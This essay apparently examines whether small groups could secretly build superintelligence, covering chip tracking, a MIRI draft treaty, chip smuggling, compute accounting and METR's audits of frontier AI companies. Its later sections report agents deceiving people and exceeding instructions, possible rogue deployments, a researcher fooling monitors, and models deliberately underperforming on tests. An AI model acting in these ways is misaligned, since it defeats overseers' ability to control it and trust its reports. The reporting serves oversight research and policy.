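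Byrnes offers the human brain as proof that such a method exists. The cortex, its outer layer, consists of about 100 million similar units, and Byrnes regards it as more or less one general learning algorithm. Its design must be simple enough to fit in the genome, yet it has let people, unchanged, invent farming, build computers and run companies, none of which our ancestors did on the savannah. Neuroscientists have many theories of how the cortex works, but no simulation based on them can do what the cortex does, so Byrnes concludes that something important remains undiscovered.

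In an earlier post, *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes treats the brain's computation as an upper bound on what a human-level AI would need, and adjusts Joseph Carlsmith's estimate somewhat downwards. Byrnes guesses that one gaming graphics card could run such an AI at human speed and might be enough to train it from scratch. With more cards in parallel, training it to adult level might take a couple of weeks. If each card learned only as fast as a person, fitting thirty years of experience into two weeks would take about 800 cards. At $2,500 each, they would cost $2 million, which is too much for most individuals but which a small company could easily afford.

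Byrnes also thinks that once the new method does anything that looks impressive, getting from there to superintelligence might take between zero and 30 person-years of work and no more than two calendar years. Language models learned quickly by imitating human text, but a brain-like system would have to work its way up to human understanding by itself. Byrnes thinks a system that could get that far could easily go further. It took a lot of work to bring AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go, to the level of a skilled human, but very little more to make it far stronger than any human. A brain-like AI could also run faster than a person, and its owners could copy it.

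If this is right, tens of thousands of people and organisations around the world could train a superintelligence once the method became known. Byrnes thinks it would be only marginally helpful for governments to know where the giant data centres are and what they are running. Researchers would do the dangerous work by experimenting with small models and publishing the results, and Byrnes thinks it is a waste of time to talk about regulating that.

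Some readers of the AI Futures Project's announcement made the same complaint about its plan. One argued that limits on large clusters would buy time but not stop researchers from finding and publishing a method that works on modest hardware. Another thought the plan was right to discount this possibility, saying that about 90% of progress in methods depends on scale, but agreed that the question matters a great deal. A third pointed out that even after such a discovery, the American and Chinese governments could probably run secret projects with more compute and knowledge than outsiders. Small groups could then build a superintelligence, but they would not necessarily be first.

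Byrnes argues that a far better method could exist even though no one has found it yet, because simple ideas can take a surprisingly long time to arrive. Wheels on suitcases did, and researchers were confused for decades about how to infer causes from data until Judea Pearl and others worked out a simple framework.

Language models might also discover a better learning method. Byrnes expected them to remain everyday research tools, like search engines, and not to become autonomous researchers. If that is wrong, they may make the discovery themselves, and the companies with the most compute can run the most of them. Byrnes replies that it hardly matters who or what makes the discovery if the world afterwards is just as dangerous. But it matters a good deal for transparency, because auditors inside a large company might see the discovery happen, whereas nobody would be watching a lone researcher.

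### The dispute between Hanson and Yudkowsky

In the 2000s, Eliezer Yudkowsky and others often discussed a scenario in which a small team builds a system that repeatedly improves itself, going from unimpressive to superintelligent within days, weeks or months on little hardware. Byrnes agrees about the speed and the hardware but thinks self-improvement isn't necessary, because by the time an AI is good enough at research to improve itself, it would already be good at everything else.

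The economist Robin Hanson debated Yudkowsky at length on the blog Overcoming Bias in 2008. Hanson expected AI to advance through many separate innovations, most of which any one team would have to get from others. He thought teams that traded and copied innovations would improve together, as firms in an economy do, and none would get far ahead of the rest. Yudkowsky thought a few deep insights could outweigh all these shared innovations, and cited the short evolutionary distance between chimpanzees and humans.

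The findings of Gundlach and colleagues support Yudkowsky on one point and Hanson on another. Progress between 2012 and 2023 came mostly from two changes, which looks more like Yudkowsky's few insights than Hanson's many small ones. But the larger of the two, the transformer, did not let a small team get far ahead of everyone else. Researchers at Google published it, others copied it, and the people with the most compute gained the most.

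*Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* makes a different objection, that hardware limits what even the cleverest programmer can achieve. Video-game programmers soon reached the limits of each new generation of machines, and no engineer is likely to get a modern game engine running on a 1970s Atari console. By analogy, even a superintelligent programmer could gain little more from existing chips. The analogy holds only if current AI software is already close to the limit of its hardware. Game programmers could measure how close they were, but nobody knows how much intelligence a graphics card could support. If the brain is a fair comparison, AI software may still have much room to improve on existing chips.

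### Does AI research need large experiments?

AI systems now do part of the work of improving AI, and they could supply enormous numbers of ideas at little cost. A small group with capable AI assistants might make rapid progress if AI research mainly lacks good ideas. If the main shortage is instead the compute to test them, many of the assistants' ideas would go untested until the group could get more chips.

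*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) favours the second possibility. Economists commonly assume that capability is the product of algorithm quality and training compute, so that improving either always helps. The paper rejects this assumption on the evidence that past algorithmic progress has brought larger gains at larger scales. As an extreme alternative, it considers a model in which better algorithms raise capability only as long as there is enough training compute to use them. In that case, even a sudden leap in algorithms from automated research would have a limited effect until somebody built more data centres, so a small group with the best algorithms could still lack the compute to produce the best AI.

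Gundlach and colleagues point out that an algorithm that works well at large scale may look mediocre in a small test, or even worse than the one it would replace. A group with few chips could therefore discard a very important algorithm without knowing it. Consistent with this, Denain and Wu found that companies use most of their research compute for work other than final training runs. But the companies may not need that much compute, since those with plenty of chips have little reason to find out how well they could manage with fewer.

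The evidence for needing large experiments also comes almost entirely from language models. In a note added to the essay in July 2026, Byrnes argues that language models' long series of efficiency gains reflects their dependence on data and compute, which a brain-like system wouldn't share. He may be right, but the case that a small group could overtake the largest developers then depends on a method nobody has built yet. The record so far favours the large developers, but it can't rule out a new kind of discovery.

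### What would tell the two views apart

Researchers could test some of the disagreement now by repeating the experiments of Gundlach and colleagues on methods invented since 2023 and on learning systems other than language models. A method that cut compute use a hundredfold or more in a training run costing a few dollars would be strong evidence for Byrnes, because nothing in the 2012–2023 record did that. The AI Futures Project also lists as an open question how much software progress would slow down if developers couldn't run large experiments. A company could investigate this by giving two teams the same AI assistants but very different amounts of compute, and comparing what they discover over a year.

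The performance of small laboratories would also help show whether compute drives progress. A small laboratory that stays a few months behind the frontier shows only that it can follow, perhaps by using published methods or released weights. If compute drives progress, it would be much harder to explain a small laboratory reaching an important capability first with a fraction of the leaders' compute.

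Progress in language models might also settle part of the question. Byrnes predicts that language models will never found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in annual revenue without human help. If they do, superintelligence may not need a new method, and the companies that own the largest data centres would probably build it first. Someone could still find a method that needs less computing power, but very powerful AI would already exist by then.

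Waiting for a visible warning from the new method wouldn't help. Byrnes expects it to look like an obscure line of research until two years or less before superintelligence, and possibly until the same week. If he is right, a lack of suspicious activity in data centres is to be expected. Looking for early signs would mean reading the papers and code that researchers post about small models, and checking which models learn unusually well for their size.

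## Can chips and data centres be tracked well enough to expose a hidden project?

Small projects leave fewer traces than large ones, so the usefulness of hardware tracking against small actors depends on how small a cluster inspectors could find and whether a dangerous project could run on a smaller one.

Proposals differ widely on how large a project or cluster must be before it is tracked. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) covers projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months, and leaves out smaller ones so that verification doesn't intrude on ordinary users. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would have governments register every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents. Scher and colleagues belong to the Technical Governance Team of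 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded.

### Why follow chips instead of searching for buildings?

Investigators could look for suspicious buildings, or they could follow chips from the factory and look for any that go missing. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think governments should do both but rely mainly on following the chips.

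Their main reason is that a state could split a large project into clusters too small to stand out. A cluster of 5,000 H100 chips draws about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes. About 500 data centres worldwide already had more than 10 megawatts of capacity, so another site of that size would attract little attention. The amount of computing that chips deliver per watt also grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year, so after five years the same computing power would need only about 0.6 megawatts.

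A search for data centres would also turn up many that are irrelevant. More than 80% of data centres' electricity went to work other than AI, and some data centres house classified government networks that no state would want to open to foreigners. AI chips, by contrast, come from fewer than 20 fabrication plants. Scher and Thiergart think a search for secret data centres might succeed if it only had to find sites with more than 50,000 chips.

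They considered a state willing to spend billions of dollars to evade a treaty. A small company has no navy or intelligence service to help it hide a data centre, but it would also have much less hardware to hide.

### From the factory to the scrapyard

To keep a chain of custody, inspectors would record each chip as it leaves the factory and track its owners and locations until it is destroyed. Owners would report their chips to a registry and update the entry whenever they sold or moved one. Scher and Thiergart think a government could set up such a registry in less than a year. The registry would contain only what owners chose to declare, so inspectors would have to compare it with manufacturers' sales records and check some of the chips in person.

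Baker and colleagues suggest checking random samples, which works much better for large diversions than for small ones. Suppose a registry lists N chips, k of them are missing, and inspectors ask to see n chips chosen at random. The chance that their sample includes none of the missing chips is about

(1 − n/N)^k.

If 10,000 of a million listed chips were missing, inspectors would need about 300 random checks to have a 95% chance of finding at least one gone. They would need about 3,000 checks if 1,000 were missing, and about 171,000 if 16 were. Even then, one missing chip might be a clerical error. Sampling could reassure two governments that neither was diverting enough chips to fill a data centre, but finding a group with two or three servers would take a nearly complete count or a tip-off.

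New chips are easier to track than existing ones. Scher and Thiergart expect that governments could prevent secret chip production for years, because so few companies make the necessary machines. But when they wrote in 2024, millions of AI chips were already in use, and they knew of no central record of where those chips were. Authorities would have to reconstruct the chips' history from the records of chipmakers, server makers and distributors.

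### Location checks on chips

A chip can also help to prove where it is. A server at a known location sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key stored inside it, and the server measures how long the reply took. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip took 10 milliseconds, the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. Network delays can make a chip seem farther away, but not closer. Several servers in different places can narrow down the location.

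This method works for a single chip, but it reveals only the chip's rough location, not what it is computing. A chip that stops replying may have been smuggled, or it may just be broken or switched off. Anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could send valid replies from a different machine.

Scher and Thiergart doubted that existing chips could protect their keys from the most capable state hackers, and thought secure new chips were at least two years away. A faster option might be to put a separate security processor next to the existing chip, in a case that disables the chip if anyone tampers with it. They estimated that this would take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and install. But inspectors would first need to find the existing chips. Baker and colleagues added that individual researchers on small budgets have repeatedly broken the hardware security of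 leading companies.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements in a US bill "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster says Nvidia staff privately told him the company could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia hasn't confirmed this. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) notes that developers have already demonstrated delay-based checks on H100s.

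A demonstration with a cooperative owner doesn't show that the method would withstand a state trying to defeat it. Location checks are more useful against small groups than against governments, because a small group would be less able to break the security. Scher and colleagues make the same point about adding the checks to existing chips through software updates, and add that owners could decline to install the update.

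### Satellites, electricity and inspectors

Satellite images, which Epoch AI uses for its public database, can reveal a large data centre by its electrical substation, cooling equipment and heat. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find sites with as few as 10,000 H100-equivalents. Electricity records can help inspectors choose sites to visit. For example, Scher and colleagues suggest inspecting all former aluminium smelters, because they already have the heavy power lines that a hidden data centre would need.

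Small clusters don't show these signs. At the power per chip in Scher and Thiergart's example, 16 H100s would draw about 19 kilowatts. That is roughly as much as 18 American homes use, and many workshops use as much.

Baker and colleagues treat satellite images and inspections for hidden clusters only as supplements to other methods. A builder could put a data centre underground or disguise it as another kind of facility, but doing so would involve more contractors, any of whom might talk.

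AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues, more optimistically, that inspectors who worked alongside a laboratory's staff, questioned them and examined the machines could make an unapproved training run extremely hard to hide. That is plausible for a laboratory that inspectors already know about, but they would first have to find a hidden one.

### People who might talk

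Investigators can learn about a hidden project from its own members. Baker and colleagues describe three ways to do this: programmes that protect and reward whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence work. Governments already use all three, so none needs new technology. They would still work if a project spread its chips over many small sites, because people would have to run those sites.

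Whether insiders expose a hidden project depends on how many people know about it and how loyal they are. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, and Google's on Gemini lists 1,254. Suppose each person who knows about a project has an independent 1% chance of reporting it. With 287 people, the chance that at least one does is 94%. With five people it is about 5%, and a lone builder has no colleagues who could report the project. The 1% is only an illustration, and a state would choose people it trusted, so the true chance for a large secret project could be much lower.

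Automation makes this worse for investigators, because a project of a given size needs fewer people as AI systems take over research and programming. Baker and colleagues expect that people would still be needed to build and maintain data centres, but a project small enough to fit in a rented room might not need those workers.

### The agreement proposed by MIRI

Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would use all of these methods to stop progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. The United States and China would lead a coalition that other countries could join. Every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents would have to be in a registered facility under continuous monitoring. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many, but a small company could afford them.

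The draft also limits the size of training runs. Anyone could train a model using up to 10²² operations without permission. A larger run would need written approval from US and Chinese inspectors at the site, and could use only methods from an approved list. The treaty would ban any run above 10²⁴ operations. For further training of a model that existed when the treaty took effect, the limit would be 10²³.

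These two sets of rules are meant to reinforce each other, because an unregistered cluster should be too slow to break the training limits. The time it needs is

time = operations ÷ (chips × speed per chip × share of peak speed achieved).

Sixteen H100s, each running at 40% of its peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, together perform 6.4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. They would take about 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds, or five years, to perform 10²⁴ operations. Scher and colleagues estimate two years because they assume 50% of peak speed and lower-precision arithmetic, which an H100 performs twice as fast.

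| Rule in the draft | Operations | 16 H100s at 40% of peak | Scher and colleagues' assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval needed above | 10²² | 18 days | 7 days |
| Limit on further training of an existing model | 10²³ | 6 months | 10 weeks |
| Limit on training a new model | 10²⁴ | 5 years | 2 years |

The registration threshold therefore gives reasonable protection against training a new model from scratch, but much less against further training of an existing one. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations and had released the weights of many of them. A group with an unregistered cluster could download one of the released models and, within months, exceed the limit on further training.

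The protection would weaken as methods improve, as with any threshold set in operations. If methods become three times more efficient each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, a single chip could do after about two and a half years what 16 did at the start. They accept that home computers would eventually become dangerous, but say that it is unclear whether anyone could monitor them and that it would be wrong to try. They would instead restrict research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train. They admit that a few researchers working on a different kind of AI with ordinary hardware would be hard to detect. Baker and colleagues think a fixed compute limit probably could not be enforced forever, and see verification as a way to gain time to build defences.

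### Could inspectors find a cluster of 16 chips?

The treaty would give governments 120 days to register every cluster above the threshold. In an appendix on finding chips, Scher and colleagues expect clusters of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents to be found on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100, but they allow two years for the rest. The table gives their untested judgements of how useful each method would be to a government searching its own territory.

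| Method | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory reporting by owners | High | High | High | High |
| Supply-chain records | High | High | Some | Some |
| Inspections | High | High | High | Some |
| Interviews and human intelligence | High | High | High | Some |
| Satellite and aerial images | High | Some | None | None |
| Electricity monitoring | Some | None | None | None |
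| Location checks through software updates | None | None | Some | Some |
| Sting operations | None | None | High | High |
| Black-market monitoring | None | Some | High | High |
| Whistleblowers | Some | Some | Some | Some |

Mandatory reporting gets a high rating even for 16 chips, but it works only if owners comply. Sting operations and black-market monitoring catch people trading chips illegally. Someone who bought 20 chips legally before the treaty and didn't report them could be exposed mainly through old sales records and informers. Scher and colleagues leave the ratings for a single chip blank and never expect to register single chips.

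Inspectors could also visit a suspected site, and the host country would have to let them in within 24 hours. In the meantime, people watching the site could search anyone who left. But the draft allows only 20 of these challenge inspections a year in each country, and all members of the treaty's Executive Council would have to agree to each one. The United States and China would be the council's first members, so either could veto an inspection on its own territory. A veto would arouse suspicion, and both governments would continue to gather intelligence independently. The limit of 20 is the larger obstacle to finding a small private group, because thousands of ordinary buildings could house a few servers.

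### What chip smuggling shows about tracking

Chip smuggling offers some evidence of how well people can hide AI hardware. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. The median is about a third of China's AI compute and 3% of the world's.

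Epoch AI estimated this figure in two ways. It added up alleged diversions from indictments and news reports, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases to get a median of about 530,000. It also multiplied the number of sellers in China by the estimated sales of each, which gave a median of about 700,000. The total depends heavily on how much smuggling investigators missed. Epoch AI's central assumption is that they noticed about a quarter, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

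Two cases account for most of the alleged diversions. US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to a front company that passed them on to China. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud provider, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, according to Bloomberg, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Nobody has proved that the rest went to China. Comparing import records with an inventory revealed the gap, and a chip registry would work the same way.

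Inspections don't help much in detecting smuggling if the inspectors are looking for something else. One broker's $120 million order was so large that Nvidia sent staff to the site to check that the equipment was properly installed. Epoch AI includes the order's 2,400 chips in its list of alleged smuggling cases.

This record shows that a ban on selling chips doesn't keep them where they are supposed to be. Missing chips are also hard to count afterwards, since the top of Epoch AI's range is more than five times the bottom. Its median estimate, 3% of the world's AI compute, is twice the 1.5% that the US and Chinese governments would fail to trace in the AI Futures Project's scenario. A treaty might do better, because China's own police would be looking for the chips too.

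But the smuggled chips don't show that anyone has hidden a working AI project. They went to many buyers, who had little reason to hide them from their own government because reselling them is legal in China. If all 660,000 H100-equivalents were H100s in one place, they would draw about 800 megawatts, nearly as much as the largest data centre in the world, and the site would be easy to see from space. The smuggling also took place without compulsory location checks or a registry, so it tested export controls, not the tracking that MIRI and others propose.

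The small deals matter more for a lone builder. One seller told The New York Times that companies ordered 200 to 300 chips at a time. If those were H100s, 300 of them could complete a training run of 10²⁴ operations in a little over three months. Epoch AI points out that an arrest can reveal a smuggler's earlier sales. However, a buyer might have finished training by then.

### Training across many sites

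Tracking is harder if a project can spread its chips across different places. In ordinary training, many chips work on different pieces of data and combine their updates after each step, so that every copy of the model stays the same. This requires very fast connections. For a model with 30 billion weights stored in two bytes each, one full update is 60 gigabytes, which takes eight minutes to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. If the chips waited that long after every step, they would be idle nearly all the time.

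Researchers have reduced the problem by letting each site train alone for many steps before it exchanges updates with the others. Large companies can also connect distant sites with fast private networks. Google trained its Gemini Ultra model across several data centres, and Scher and Thiergart cite an outside estimate of 12 to 19 groups of 4,096 chips, or about 49,000 to 78,000 in total. So training at the frontier doesn't require a single building. But Google owned all the sites and the network between them, so its run isn't evidence that strangers could do the same over home internet connections.

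Scher and Thiergart give the example of a project that divides the 100,000 H100s it needs among 20 sites. Inspectors would then have to look for sites of 5,000 chips. Even if dividing the chips raised the project's cost by 30%, a state determined to break a treaty could afford it.

The same approach would weaken MIRI's registration threshold. Sixty sites with 16 H100s each could together perform 10²⁴ operations in about a month if spreading out the work didn't slow it down. Their chips would cost about $30 million. Under the draft treaty, chips networked to work together count as one cluster, so this would be illegal, but inspectors would need to discover that the sites were connected. To make such evasion harder, the draft would also restrict research into training methods that work outside monitored facilities.

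Home computers would be harder to track, because their owners have never had to register them and a government would have to intrude on millions of people. Scher and Thiergart note that cryptocurrency miners already pool their machines, and Baker and colleagues acknowledge that training on thousands of consumer devices would undermine every method based on AI chips. Both teams expect informers or intelligence agencies to notice such a network because it would involve so many people. That is likely if the network is made up of volunteers, who would need to recruit one another, but less likely if one owner has a warehouse full of gaming cards.

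### What is law and what is in use

Current measures are mostly export licences, satellite monitoring by outsiders, and manufacturers' checks on their customers. Nvidia announced in December 2025 that it had developed technology that could meet some of the proposed Chip Security Act's requirements, according to *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*.

That bill would be the first US law to require tracking mechanisms for exported AI chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in March 2026, a week after the Supermicro indictment (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). An amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2026) in June would give the Commerce Department a year after enactment to issue a final rule. By 8 December the House had added the bill to its annual defence bill, according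 to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), and Bloomberg reported that Congress was on track to pass it within days.

The committee's version would let the Commerce Department choose among several mechanisms, including periodic audits, rather than require location checks on every chip. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) argues that a company that knows when auditors are coming can move chips beforehand, so visits should be random or at very short notice.

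A separate bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, would reward people who report smuggling. The Senate passed it in May 2026, but the House still had to act (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026). The Commerce Department would have to create a secure online portal for the reports, according to California Insider's *Senate passes legislation to create whistleblower program to stop smuggling*.

Both bills are meant to keep American chips out of China. In the committee's version, the Chip Security Act's tracking requirement covers only chips that companies export or move within a foreign country, so it would not apply to a group in the United States that bought its chips there.

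## How can training runs and capabilities be made visible?

Even a complete chip registry would show only who owns the chips and where they are. The same chips can run a model for customers one day and train a new one the next. A government could therefore know about every data centre a company uses without knowing how fast the company is moving towards superintelligence.

Dean and Larsen give two examples of how an AI company might divide up its compute. In the second, the company has deliberately slowed down by moving compute away from research that makes models more capable.

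| Use of compute | Without a slowdown | With a slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Research that makes models more capable | 64% | 19% |
| Customer work that feeds back into training | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer work | 19% | 51% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, such as safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The first two rows count as capabilities work, which falls from 66% of the total to 20%. Satellite images of the company's data centres would look the same in both cases.

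Looking for training runs wouldn't be enough either. In reinforcement learning, a common training method, a model attempts many tasks and is rewarded for succeeding. Producing the attempts is inference, so the chips do much the same work as when they serve customers, and an observer has to know what the work is for to tell the two apart.

### A public account of compute

Dean and Larsen's four-step scheme, published in November 2026, would have companies account for their compute much as they do for money.

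The company first logs every job that runs on its chips, measured in chip-hours. For a research job, Dean and Larsen want the log to record the owner, the type of chip, the time, the code and the data. It would also record which AI agent, if any, started the job, and any jobs or agents that the job itself started, so that an auditor could trace work that agents gave to other agents. For customer work, the log would record the account, the model, the number of tokens and whether the results are used in training. It would also include the transcript, unless the company has agreed with the customer not to keep one.

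Next, the company converts the hours on different chips into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, and classifies the jobs using AI and human reviewers. Anything that helps make models more capable counts as capabilities work, even if it also makes them safer. Dean and Larsen admit that they have no precise definition of this category and that many cases are borderline. The company also estimates how much of its compute was idle because machines were broken, kept as spares, or new and not yet in use.

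In the third step, the company would publish the shares, perhaps every two weeks, along with its method, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. It would also describe, say, 30 projects from outside the capabilities category, chosen at random in proportion to the compute they use. Finally, an outside auditor would verify the disclosure.

The random sample is there to catch mislabelled projects. If a disguised capabilities project uses a share s of the compute in the sampled category, the chance that it appears among 30 draws is

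1 − (1 − s)³⁰.

A project using a tenth of the category's compute would have a 96% chance of appearing in any one disclosure, and a project using a hundredth would have a 26% chance. After a year of fortnightly disclosures, even the smaller project would almost certainly have appeared. But the company would write the project's description, so someone would still have to notice if it was misleading.

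Publishing shares of all research compute, not only notices of large training runs, would also help reveal research on methods. Lifland argues that if a government delays training runs but lets this research continue, large companies will accumulate improvements they haven't yet used. These could cause a sudden jump in capabilities when training resumes. In the meantime, other states could steal the improvements, or they could spread more widely, including to small actors.

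### How much could a company still hide?

Dean and Larsen don't think the basic version of their scheme could verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies a strong motive to cheat. A company could do research on outside compute that the log doesn't cover, or label capabilities work as something else. Executives might lie, or employees might hide a project from them. Lifland adds that a company could let the models it sells do AI research as ordinary customer work and then bring the results back into the company.

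Dean and Larsen suggest making lying riskier by putting the figures in documents that carry legal penalties, eventually including financial disclosures. A chief executive who could be liable for a false figure would have good reason to check it. They think further auditing measures could keep the error to about 6%, even if companies were trying to cheat. They published the scheme quickly because they consider the matter urgent, and say they are not very confident in any single detail.

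If the 6% refers to a company's total compute, a company with a million H100-equivalents would have 60,000 chips within that margin, enough to perform 10²⁶ operations in about seven weeks at 40% of peak speed. An error of that size might be acceptable for judging whether a company had slowed down, but it would not rule out a secret team with far more hardware than any small actor has.

### Guarantees built into the chips

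An auditor who relies on a company's logs has to trust that the company didn't alter them. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a device, called a flexHEG, that would produce trustworthy records itself. It combines a sealed enclosure around an AI chip with a second processor, the guarantee processor, which sits between the chip and the outside world and can read all the data and instructions going in and out.

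If a treaty limited training runs to a certain number of operations, each guarantee processor would keep a record of its chip's work and sign it with a secret key. The processors would then combine their records over encrypted connections and release a single signed statement that the model's training stayed under the limit. Inspectors would not learn the exact number of operations, the model's weights or its design. With records from every device in a data centre, the owner could also prove that nobody had trained a model above the limit there.

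If someone tried to open the enclosure, the device would erase the key, so the chip could no longer sign anything. It could also destroy the chip by blowing tiny fuses. Petrie and colleagues want the design to be open source so that rival governments could check it for themselves. The owner, or a group of states, could also set rules that the chip would enforce, such as stopping a training run that exceeds the limit.

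The same device could show that a test took place and reveal the model's score without revealing the model. But a developer might train the model to do badly on purpose, so the score may understate what the model can do. Petrie and colleagues call this a very difficult open problem.

FlexHEGs are some way from deployment. When the proposal appeared in April 2025, Nvidia's technology for encrypted computing did not yet work across several chips, which any large training run requires. Petrie and colleagues were confident that some version was technically feasible, but warned that early versions might have weaker security and support only simple rules. They also acknowledged that flexHEGs could govern only the frontier of AI. A small actor using older chips or gaming cards would not have the device.

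Some checks might not need new chips. The forum post *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* considers tapping a data centre's network connections and recomputing its outputs to confirm that the outputs came from the declared work. This could limit hidden data to less than 0.01% of the connection's capacity, too little to send out the results of secret reinforcement learning. The post estimates that governments would need about a year to introduce such measures and about two for sturdier features on the chips. Developers might take at least another year to find training methods that avoid the checks, unless AI speeds up their research.

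### METR's report on four AI companies

Compute records show how much effort a company puts into making its models more capable, but not how capable they have become. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, access to their most capable internal models for its first *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026. They also shared non-public information, such as how they used those models.

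METR's *Progress Report* (2026) examines what AI agents inside the companies could do, whether the agents would attempt harmful actions and whether safeguards would stop them. The researchers ran benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own systems. They also examined incidents that the companies had reported privately, and asked about the models' architecture and the systems that monitored them.

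METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it going if the company made a serious effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. A chip registry would not reveal a rogue deployment running on a known company's registered chips, but complete logs of what those chips were doing might reveal it.

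On hard tasks, the agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their instructions in order to finish the task or appear to have finished it. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which the agents had taken extreme actions to gain long-term power. The companies' monitoring caught many harmful actions but varied in quality.

One METR researcher tested Anthropic's monitoring from inside the company by acting as a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the plan almost immediately if they had also seen the researcher's notes and brainstorming, so METR thought a current model would find it very hard to do the same. A written questionnaire would probably not have revealed this.

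### What METR couldn't ask or publish

Ajeya Cotra ran the process for METR. Her main complaint, in *Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026), is that METR had to decide in advance what it was looking for. Each question needed an obvious connection to the risk that a model might act against its developers' wishes. METR could ask whether models reasoned in a form that people can't read, and all four companies answered that they had not built models that way. But it couldn't ask a company to describe its training process in detail, even though the answer might have revealed problems that nobody had thought of.

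The companies' lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers before METR received them. The companies could also redact anything they had shared, so for months only a few people at METR could see and discuss all the evidence. Cotra says many new considerations came up once a wider group could discuss the material. Cotra would prefer companies to publish nearly all their research, but expects that people will have to settle for outside auditing.

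Auditors have since gained more access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced in October that a METR team was starting to receive access similar to an employee's. The company said it could not publish all its safety-related information because some would help malicious people and some, such as details of compute and training, is commercially sensitive. Instead, it would let evaluators see the information and publish their conclusions.

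The public can see much less than the evaluators. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redacted details were confidential and might help rival developers move faster. That is a serious reason, since the same details could also help a small actor. Under the agreement, METR could at least say that Anthropic had redacted material and whether the findings depended on it.

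*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports the assessment's finding that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of about 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's own contribution to the research probably accounted for most of the acceleration.

A summary can also hide how close a company is to a threshold it has set. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version that METR read. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just under 2. Anthropic considered a figure above 2 plausible, but thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from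 one of the private indicators. The public statement may have been accurate, but it left out how close the estimate was to 2.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. But unlike the company, METR thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

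### Tests that fall behind the models

Even a fully open company might not know exactly what its models can do. METR measures a model's software ability by how many hours a human expert would need for the tasks the model can complete at least half the time. In May 2026, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached about 17 hours. *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI* (Bello, 2026) reports METR's warning that its tasks could not give reliable results above 16 hours. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also found that the capabilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

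Evaluators can also disagree about the same model. Researchers at Fudan University found in 2024 that models from Meta and Alibaba could copy themselves, a capability they had defined as a red line. When Shanghai AI Laboratory later tested the same models, it found that none had crossed this red line. Bello adds that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so they may behave differently and hide a dangerous ability.

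Companies can change the thresholds too. Anthropic's original threshold for chemical and biological weapons covered models that could significantly help certain groups make and use them. In April 2026 the company acknowledged that its new model met this threshold if the wording was read very literally, but it judged that the model did not reach the intended level of risk. It rewrote the threshold in May. The new wording may be more accurate, but the change makes it harder for outsiders to check whether the company has kept its original promise.

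### Models that companies don't release

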